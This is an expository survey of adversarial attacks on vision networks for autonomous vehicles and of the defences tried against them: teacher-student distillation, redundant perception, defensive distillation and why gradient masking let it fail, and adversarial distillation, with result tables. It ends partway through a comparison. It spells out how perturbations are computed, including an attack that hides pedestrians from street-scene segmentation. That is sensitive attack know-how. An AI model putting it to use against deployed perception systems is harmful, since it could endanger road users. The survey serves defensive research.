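# Teacher-student training and redundant perception as defences against adversarial inputs

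## Adversarial inputs, teachers, students and redundant channels

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. The change to an image can be so slight that a person sees no difference from the original. This matters for cars, drones and robots that use neural networks to interpret camera images and act on the results. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out that perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, so misreading an image can cause a steering error.

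Researchers have tried two kinds of defence that sometimes overlap. In teacher-student training, one network (the student) learns to imitate another that is already trained (the teacher). Redundant perception uses several networks, tasks or sensors to perceive the same scene, then cross-checks their outputs or takes a majority vote. The two combine easily, since a teacher and a student given the same image already produce two predictions to compare. The phrase "intelligent redundancy" for this combination comes from *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues at TU Braunschweig and Volkswagen.

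### Semantic segmentation and its score

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. The network computes a probability for every class at each pixel and labels the pixel with the most probable one. Bär and colleagues used ICNet, a network light enough to process about 19 full-resolution street images a second on one graphics card of the time. They tested it on Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street scenes with 19 commonly used classes.

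The usual score is mean intersection-over-union, or mIoU:

$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\frac{TP(s)}{TP(s)+FP(s)+FN(s)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes. For a class $s$, $TP$ counts the pixels the network correctly assigned to that class, $FP$ those it wrongly assigned to it, and $FN$ those it missed. Suppose 100 pixels show a pedestrian, and the network finds 80 of them but also marks 20 pixels of road as pedestrian. The score for that class is 80/(80+20+20), or 0.67. ICNet reached an mIoU of 67.26% on the Cityscapes validation images.

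Because mIoU gives each of the 19 classes equal weight, an attack that erased every pedestrian and disturbed nothing else would lower it by at most 5.3 percentage points. A modest fall in mIoU can therefore hide a fatal error, and a defence that restores most of the mIoU may still leave pedestrians undetected.

### How an attacker computes the change

Training a network means computing a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and then adjusting the network's weights to bring it down. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to push the loss up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step is often enough. Their fast gradient sign method computes

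$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function discards everything but that direction, so every value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation bound, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the street-scene attacks below mostly use 8 or 10, about 3 or 4% of the range.

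Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain how such a small change can affect a network's output. If $n$ inputs enter a sum with weights of average magnitude $m$, and the attacker changes each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays tiny, and a colour image of 1024 by 2048 pixels has about 6.3 million inputs. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Deep networks are more than one weighted sum, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. In its tests on handwritten digits, with a generous bound of a quarter of the brightness range, one network misread 89.4% of the attacked images.

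The one-step method trades strength for speed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated it in small steps, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\big\}$$

The clipping function resets any pixel that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ to the limit. They used a step $\alpha$ of one brightness level, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten for a bound of 8. Projected gradient descent, now a standard attack, is the same procedure from a random starting point inside the permitted range. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and so reverses the sign of the step to reduce the loss for that answer.

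Attacks with more steps are usually stronger, but Bär and colleagues found that the one-step version of a targeted attack damaged ICNet more than the iterated version did. Researchers in an earlier study had seen the same effect on Cityscapes but not on a second dataset, and suspected that a property of the images caused it.

### Removing the pedestrians

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that removes the people from a segmented street scene and leaves the rest believable. A simple plausibility check is less likely to catch this than an attack that scrambles the whole scene, which it might detect.

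The attacker first runs the network on the clean image and keeps the resulting segmentation, so no true labels are needed. The attacker then changes each pixel classified as a pedestrian to the class of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, which replaces pedestrians with surrounding classes such as road, pavement or wall. An iterated attack uses this altered segmentation as its target output.

Pedestrians fill few pixels, so a loss averaged equally over the image gives nearly all its weight to preserving the background. With that loss, the attack hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels. Metzen and colleagues therefore gave the pedestrian pixels a weight of 0.9999 and the rest 0.0001. They also dropped from the loss any pixel that the network already assigned to its target class with a confidence above 0.75, so that the optimisation focused on the remaining pixels.

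A separate calculation for every frame would hardly be practical in a moving car, so they averaged the gradient over 1,700 training images to get one fixed pattern, a universal perturbation, that could be added to any image. At a bound of 10, it hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels in images not used to make it and left 86% of the background unchanged. At a bound of 5 it hid 81% of the pedestrian pixels, and at 2 it hid 34%. The same pattern hid 84.5% on CamVid, another set of street scenes.

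The designers of the universal perturbation thought that a person looking closely would probably find the segmentation suspiciously patchy. A perturbation computed for a single image works better, achieving both aims almost perfectly. When Bär and colleagues ran the single-image attack on ICNet, the pedestrians disappeared from the segmentation and the other classes in their examples stayed in place.

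### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can touch

Everything so far assumed a white-box attack, which the attacker computes with full knowledge of the network's weights. An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on another network and hoping that it carries over. Metzen and colleagues built a universal pattern on one segmentation network to make it output a fixed, unrelated street scene, then added the pattern to the input of a different network, PSPNet. PSPNet's score fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its output had an overlap of only 9.5% with the scene the attacker wanted. The attacker could ruin the second network's output but not choose it. That is mildly encouraging for defences that compare two networks, although the experiment did not use the pedestrian attack, and networks do share weaknesses.

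*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence has been completely specified, by an attacker who exploits knowledge of that defence. The difference between this and a white-box attack matters when a system has several parts. For example, a car might run two networks and brake when they disagree about pedestrians. A white-box attack on one network removes the pedestrians from its output, but the networks then disagree and the car brakes. An adaptive attacker includes both networks and the disagreement rule in the loss, and searches for a single pattern that hides the pedestrians from both. Results against the weaker attacker don't show whether such a pattern exists within the bound, so the system needs to be tested against the adaptive one.

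Claims that a defence withstands adversarial inputs have often misled people. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences that had passed review at leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended network. A common fault in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack designed against a different defence. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the design of adaptive attacks can't be automated. To judge a report that a defence "survived adaptive attack", readers therefore need to know which attack was used and how hard the evaluators tried to make it succeed.

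Attacks also differ in where the change enters. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the pixel values after the camera has recorded them. Bär and colleagues suggest that this could happen in traffic if cars that share sensor data by radio receive doctored images from outside. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene before the camera records it, for example with a sticker on a road sign or a printed patch.

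Physical attacks have to work across changes in distance, angle and lighting. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarially altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and passed the results to an image classifier. A large fraction still fooled it, although nobody had designed them to survive printing. The conditions were favourable, with ordinary indoor light and the camera pointing almost straight at the page. The universal pedestrian pattern requires exact control over every pixel of the recorded image and, according to the paper that introduced it, does not directly give a physical attack. Stickers and patches can change pixels by any amount but cover only a small area, so a defence that works against small changes across the whole image is not guaranteed to work against them.

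### Teachers, students and temperature

Knowledge distillation trains a student on a teacher's output probabilities instead of, or alongside, the true labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress large networks into small ones and did not address security. They observed that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers carry information. For a picture of a BMW, a teacher might assign a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", a difference that the label "BMW" alone omits.

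The trouble is that a confident teacher gives wrong answers probabilities close to zero, where they hardly affect the training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the output with a temperature $T$. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary output. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

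Take the three-class example in *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) and attach street labels to it. For one pixel the teacher gives pedestrian 0.95, rider 0.04 and road 0.01. At temperature 3 the same scores become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. The student's task is to match these numbers, and the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's. It is zero when the two agree.

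Now suppose the student has the small classes the wrong way round, with rider 0.01 and road 0.04. Training on the true label alone cannot correct this, because that loss looks only at the 0.95 for pedestrian. The KL divergence at temperature 1 registers the mistake faintly, at 0.042. At temperature 3 the figure is 0.038, which looks no better until one includes a correction. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients by a factor of about $T^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the term by $T^2$ to compensate. Nine times 0.038 is 0.34, eight times the pull at temperature 1. The full loss is then

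$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}\big(y, q^{(1)}\big) + \lambda\, T^2\, \text{KL}\big(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big)$$

with CE the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the true label and $\lambda$ the weight on the teacher. (The original paper writes cross-entropy in the second term as well. The two versions differ by a quantity that the student cannot influence.) After training, the student runs at temperature 1. For segmentation the same loss applies at every pixel, and some methods have the student copy the teacher's internal features too.

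On handwritten digits, the large teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from labels alone, and 74 when it also learned from the teacher at temperature 20. In another test, the student's training images included no 3s. With one constant in its output layer corrected, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. This helps explain why people hoped a student might also inherit its teacher's robustness, and why it might inherit the teacher's blind spots too.

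### Adversarial training

Nothing in the distillation loss mentions an attacker. Adversarial training puts one in. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most while moving no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent and updates the weights on the attacked images. It must attack the next batch using the updated weights, because each update changes which perturbations are effective.

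If training found the exact inner maximum and brought the loss there close to zero, no attack within the bound could succeed. But gradient search finds only local peaks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found peaks of very similar height. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients would find much higher ones. This is good evidence but not proof, because they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

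On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% under transfer attacks. Later work has achieved much higher accuracy, but the gap between the two figures shows how much testing with transfer attacks alone can overstate a defence's robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier, one-step form of adversarial training had cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When that network was still wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%, which is a problem for any scheme that uses low confidence to detect attacks.

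Adversarial distillation joins the two ideas: the student must match a robust teacher on attacked inputs.

### Redundancy, and the difference between detecting and absorbing

Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines the term as "provision of more than one means for performing a function". A note adds that the means can be deliberately different to reduce common-mode failures, in which a single cause makes several of them fail together. In perception, the means are channels, which can be networks, tasks or sensors that observe the same scene.

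Redundant channels can protect against attack only if they differ from each other. If two channels each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If the same cause makes both fail, they fail together once in a thousand. Attackers look for such shared causes. For example, running two identical copies of ICNet on separate computers protects a car against a burnt-out chip, but a perturbation that hides a pedestrian from one copy also hides the pedestrian from the other.

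A defence can aim to detect an attack, by raising an alarm on the attacked input, or to absorb it, by keeping the output correct despite the attack. Published results are hard to compare unless readers distinguish between these aims. In the pedestrian attack, a system that detects the attack reports that something is wrong with the image, and the car must then decide what to do without a trustworthy segmentation, while a system that absorbs the attack still marks the pedestrian. Detection needs two measurements, the share of attacks caught and the share of clean images that set off a false alarm. Robust accuracy or mIoU under attack measures absorption.

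Adversarial training and distillation from a robust teacher are meant to absorb attacks, so that the model's output stays correct despite them. Comparing a teacher with its student, or one task or sensor with another, is mainly a way to detect attacks, because a disagreement between two channels does not show which one is right. With three or more channels, a majority vote can also absorb an attack, as long as the attack has not compromised most of them.

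Bär and colleagues raise redundancy only in their closing pages, as a suggestion for future research that they did not test in that article. They write that ensembles of input-cleaning defences "could be promising", and add "intelligent redundancy, e.g., by teacher-student approaches" to the same sentence. Their experiments tested two ways of cleaning images. One replaced each small patch of the image with the most similar patch from a stock of a million clean ones, and the other smoothed each pixel by averaging it with pixels in similar surroundings. Combining the two restored the segmentation best, but the attacks were computed on the undefended ICNet, and Bär and colleagues note that other researchers had already broken defences of this general type. They also cite a 2019 teacher-student study by some of the same researchers, in which a student network kept changing so that an attacker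 would struggle to keep up with it. They concluded only that this scheme, combined with simple voting on the outputs, could be a promising defence.

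## Defensive distillation and why its protection failed

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) were the first to use it as a defence, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a student of exactly the same design as its teacher and reported that a leading attack then almost always failed. They used no attacked images in training, so their result implied that distillation alone could make a network robust, a claim that stood for about eight months.

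### The procedure and the first results

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on labelled images with the softmax temperature $T$ set well above 1.
2. Run the teacher on the same images, still at temperature $T$, and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at temperature $T$.
4. Run this student at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues hoped the softer targets would stop the student from overfitting its training images, so that it would respond more smoothly to small changes in an image.

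The researchers tested defensive distillation on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, using a saliency map attack that some of them had helped to design. The attack changes a few pixels by a large amount, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly. In each round, it uses gradients to estimate which pixels would most raise the target class's score and lower the others, then sets those pixels to an extreme value. The attack counted as a failure if it needed more than 112 changes, since a person would probably notice that many. For each network, the researchers made 900 attempts, trying to move 100 test images into each of the nine wrong classes.

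| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

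In the original paper, Papernot and colleagues considered an attacker who knew of the defence, but found it "not clear how he could exploit this". They reasoned that existing attacks were already close to optimal against any network, though they warned that attacks they had not tried might work.

### Why the gradient vanished

Distillation made the network's gradients very small. At temperature 100, it raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network, one whose output barely changes when the image changes a little. They supported this reading by deriving that, for fixed logits (the network's raw scores), raising the temperature shrinks the gradient of the softmax output.

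During training at temperature 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the student must learn logits about 100 times larger to match its teacher. At temperature 1, the softmax no longer shrinks the logits, which remain large. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in their own distilled network.

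With two classes the consequence takes one line of algebra. Let $m$ be the margin, the logit of the leading class minus the logit of the other, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ be the probability of the leading class. Then

$$\nabla_x\, p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_x\, m$$

At a margin of 5, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0066, which is large enough for an attacker to use. Distillation at temperature 10 raises the margin to 50, where the factor is about $2\times10^{-22}$. At temperature 100 the margin becomes 500 and the factor about $10^{-217}$. The 32-bit numbers that Papernot and colleagues used can't represent a positive value much below $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The other term, $\nabla_x m$, grows only by a factor of $T$, which is far too little to compensate.

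### How Carlini and Wagner got the gradient back

The first break also came in July 2016. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, kept the saliency map attack but divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax when computing gradients, which undid the inflation. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST at temperature 100, the attack made the network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. The comparison shows no sign that distillation protected the network. It doesn't show that distillation made the network more vulnerable, because, as Carlini and Wagner cautioned, they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

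Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the pixel-picking with an optimisation that has become a standard attack. For a target class $t$, the attacker searches for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The first term keeps the change small. The second stays positive as long as some other class leads the target. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them, and the attacker searches for the smallest value that still produces a misclassification. Setting $\kappa$ above zero asks for a target class that wins by a clear margin, which is useful for transfer attacks. Since $f$ works on logits and never passes through the softmax, the factor $p(1-p)$ does not appear.

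Using logits was not enough by itself. The original saliency map attack also used them, and it too failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the attack treating every change in a logit as equally important, even for classes that had no chance of being predicted. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a loss on the difference between logits avoids this problem because only the target's logit and the highest logit among the other classes matter, and the attacker can bring the gap between them to zero however large it is at the start.

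Carlini and Wagner built versions of the attack for three measures of how much an image changes. All three versions succeeded on 100% of the images tested, on both distilled and ordinary networks. The table gives the average change needed to get an image classified as a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
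|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation pushed adversarial inputs somewhat further from the original images, most of all on CIFAR-10, where the Euclidean distance nearly doubled to 0.60. But spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that distance changes each value by less than three brightness levels out of 255, so an observer would still see the same picture.

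Carlini and Wagner's temperature experiment is more damaging to the original claim. They trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one. The saliency map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But with the new attack, the average distance to an adversarial input had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make the fast gradient sign method succeed, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a simple targeted version of the fast gradient attack gets past defensive distillation, and argued that success depends on having a target rather than on the attack's sophistication. This is plausible from the algebra for two classes, where $p$ is the probability the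 network gives the correct class. An untargeted attacker increases the loss $-\ln p$, whose slope with respect to the margin has size $1-p$ and approaches zero when the network is confident. A targeted attacker decreases $-\ln(1-p)$, whose slope has size $p$, which is then nearly 1. This works only if the software computes the logarithm directly from the logits, without first rounding the small probability to zero. Carlini and Wagner's one-step attack was also targeted but failed, so the disagreement may be due to implementation.

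### Hiding the gradient without moving the boundary

A network's decision boundary is the set of images at which two classes tie, with a margin of zero. Multiplying every margin by 100 doesn't move this boundary or change any image's class. Robustness depends on the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial input, and that distance also stays the same. The computed gradient drops to zero, but this only removes the attacker's usual way to find such an input.

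Papernot and colleagues noted that an ideally trained student would converge to its teacher and so share all of the teacher's adversarial inputs. They attributed the improvement they measured to real training falling short of this ideal. The inflated logits are a simpler explanation, in which the teacher plays little part. A single network trained on ordinary labels at temperature 100 and run at temperature 1 should show much the same vanishing gradient.

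A transfer attack tests the defence directly because it needs no gradient from the defended network. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial digits on an ordinary network and tried them on a distilled one. Raising $\kappa$ made the ordinary network misclassify the digits more confidently. Nearly every attack transferred between two ordinary networks once $\kappa$ reached 20. Distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it, since every attack succeeded against the distilled network once $\kappa$ reached 40.

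The defence's inventors accepted the result. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) reported that attackers could evade the original method by transfer and by optimisation. It attributed the failure to gradient masking, in which the defence removes the gradients that attacks rely on but does not correct the model's errors. The paper proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network classifies each training image about 20 times with random parts of the network switched off, and the spread of its outputs measures its uncertainty. The student learns to assign a matching share of probability to an extra "outlier" class, so it can flag a suspicious image as well as classify it correctly.

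Papernot and McDaniel tested the variant only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the student wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of them. The student handled a large share of the smaller perturbations from two older attacks, but Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack still succeeded at some settings. To check for masking, they compared white-box attacks with transfer attacks and found similar success rates. This was a better test than the first paper's but weaker than an adaptive attack, because nobody designed an attack around the outlier class, and detectors have a history of failing against attackers who know about them.

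### Masking in other defences

Defensive distillation was an early example of gradient masking, a fault that proved common in later defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

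The attacks matched the way each defence hid its gradient. Some defences first cleaned the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. The attacker ran this step as normal but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. When a defence changed the image randomly, the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences passed the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded, so the attacker rewrote the problem in different variables to avoid the chain.

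Adversarial training was one of the two approaches that did not depend on masking. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacks could change each pixel by at most about 8 brightness levels, close to the 46% they had reported. The attacks succeeded on more than half of the images, but they didn't overturn the original claim. The paper also notes that training against one measure of change gives only limited protection against attacks limited by other measures.

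It lists signs that should make a reader suspect masking:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterated one.
- A transfer attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing within the bound finds adversarial inputs that gradient search misses.
- Raising the bound doesn't raise the attacker's success, or an unlimited bound still leaves some images correctly classified.

Defensive distillation would have failed the second test, since transfer worked where the older white-box attacks did not.

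Distillation is still used in this field, but in a different role. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent research as showing that adversarial training is the real source of robustness and that distillation efficiently passes it on to a student. The paper offers this as background and does not test it separately, but its method is based on it. The teacher has already undergone adversarial training, and the student learns from it on attacked images.

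## Training a small network on a robust teacher

Adversarial training works best on large networks, which the computer in a drone or small robot may not be able to run. For *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) collected fifteen publicly available robust classifiers for CIFAR-10. The most robust has 366 million parameters (adjustable weights), while ResNet-18, a common small network, has about 11 million.

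In adversarial distillation, a developer trains a large robust network on a server, uses it to teach a small student, and installs only the student in the vehicle. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) gives the usual reason, which is that adversarial training needs a high-capacity network and lightweight networks benefit less from it. Once installed, the student has to withstand attacks on its own. This makes testing simpler than for a system with several channels, because an attacker who knows the student's weights knows the whole defence.

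Most of the results below use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Some use the network's gradients and others only query its outputs. An image counts as correct only if all four fail to change its class. The perturbation bound is 8 brightness levels out of 255 unless stated otherwise.

### What the student copies, and on which images

A student that copies a robust teacher only on clean images learns almost none of its robustness. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried this with a teacher and student of the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The teacher kept 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack and the student kept 0.52%, even though the student was slightly more accurate on clean images. When they instead gave the student attacked images and trained it to match the teacher's output on the clean originals, it kept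 41.64%. This supports the view Takahashi and colleagues offered as background, that the robustness comes from training on attacked images.

The methods differ in how they compute those attacked images and in what the student has to match. Write $p_T$ and $p_S$ for the output probabilities of the teacher and the student. The basic method is ARD, which Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. The inner step is an ordinary attack on the student using the true label $y$:

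$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \text{CE}\big(y,\,p_S(x+\delta)\big)$$

The outer step trains the student on the result:

$$\min_\theta\; (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(y,\,p_S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

This is Hinton and colleagues' distillation loss, except that the student receives the attacked image while the teacher receives the clean one. Here $\tau$ is the temperature.

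RSLAD, from Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removes the true label altogether. The attack looks for the image on which the student departs furthest from the teacher's clean output, and both terms of the training loss use that same output as their target:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \text{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x+\delta)\big)$$

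$$\min_\theta\; (1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

Zi and colleagues argue that the benefit does not come from the labels being soft. They report that robustness does not improve with soft labels from a non-robust teacher or with label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the wrong classes.

In both methods the teacher's target stays fixed while the attack moves the image. AdaAD, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, shows the attacked image to the teacher as well:

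$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \text{KL}\big(p_T(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_S(x+\delta)\big), \qquad \min_\theta\; \text{KL}\big(p_T(x+\delta^*)\,\|\,p_S(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

The search now finds the point within the bound where the two networks' outputs differ most, and training moves the student's output towards the teacher's there. This takes more compute, because every step of the attack needs a gradient through the large teacher as well as the small student. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) describes IGDM, an add-on to such methods that compares how much each network's output changes between $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$. A robust network is nearly linear over such short distances, so this change is roughly $2\delta$ times the gradient. Matching the changes therefore makes the student's gradient resemble the teacher's without computing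 either gradient.

Melis and colleagues worked out what the distillation term does to the student in the ARD and RSLAD form. For each class $i$, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit is

$$p_{S,i}(x+\delta) - p_{T,i}(x)$$

which is exactly the slope of adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. The training stops pushing once the student's probabilities on the attacked image equal the teacher's. If the teacher gives pedestrian 0.95 and rider 0.04, the student's target is a margin of $\ln(0.95/0.04)$, or about 3.2, between those two logits. A true label puts all the probability on pedestrian, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and no finite margin is enough. The teacher's uncertainty therefore limits how large the logits grow, whereas defensive distillation inflated them.

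### Teachers that are wrong on the student's images

A robust teacher has learned to resist attacks on itself, but during distillation it may have to classify images altered to fool the student, and it sometimes gets these wrong. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) proposed introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), which sets the teacher's influence separately for each image. If the teacher classifies the attacked image correctly, the student relies on it fully. If the teacher is right on the clean image but wrong on the attacked one, the student mixes the teacher's probabilities with its own. In the remaining cases, the student uses only its own probabilities.

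A method from October 2026 looks for images on which the teacher is especially good. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, search for two altered versions of each training image at once, $x'$ for the student and $x''$ for the teacher, both within the bound:

$$\max_{x',\,x''}\; D\big(p_S(x'),\,p_T(x'')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE}\big(y,\,p_T(x'')\big) \le \text{CE}\big(y,\,p_T(x)\big)$$

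$D$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. The constraint requires the teacher to be at least as confident of the true class on $x''$ as on the clean image. If a step violates this constraint, the search resets $x''$ to the clean image. Given $x'$, the student then learns to match a mixture of the teacher's outputs, with weight 0.3 on the output for $x''$ and 0.7 on the output for $x'$.

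Suppose that no logit of the teacher changes by more than $L$ for each unit of change in the pixels. An attacker must then change some pixel by at least $\gamma/2L$ to overturn a margin of $\gamma$. A lower loss guarantees a larger margin, so the teacher's answer is harder to overturn at $x''$. Such a point might therefore make a good target, but it doesn't follow that the student becomes more robust.

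Much of the method's performance comes from the joint search. A ResNet-18 student reached 52.46% accuracy under AutoAttack with the joint search, against 51.01% with finding $x''$ first and then attacking the student. With the joint search, using either target alone gave about 51.8%.

### How much the teacher adds

Li and colleagues also ran the older methods themselves, with one teacher and two kinds of student. For comparison, they trained networks of the same size as the students without a teacher. The teacher was a large WideResNet that scored 84.75% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 54.33% under AutoAttack. One kind of student was MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones.

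| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNet-V2, clean | MobileNet-V2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.28% | 0.00% | 91.82% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 82.50% | 48.04% | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| TRADES | 82.78% | 47.63% | 80.98% | 46.51% |
| Squeeze training | 83.43% | 50.01% | 80.05% | 47.12% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% | 81.80% | 48.67% |
| IAD | 82.84% | 50.10% | 81.44% | 48.06% |
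| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 83.11% | 50.28% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 83.86% | 49.95% |
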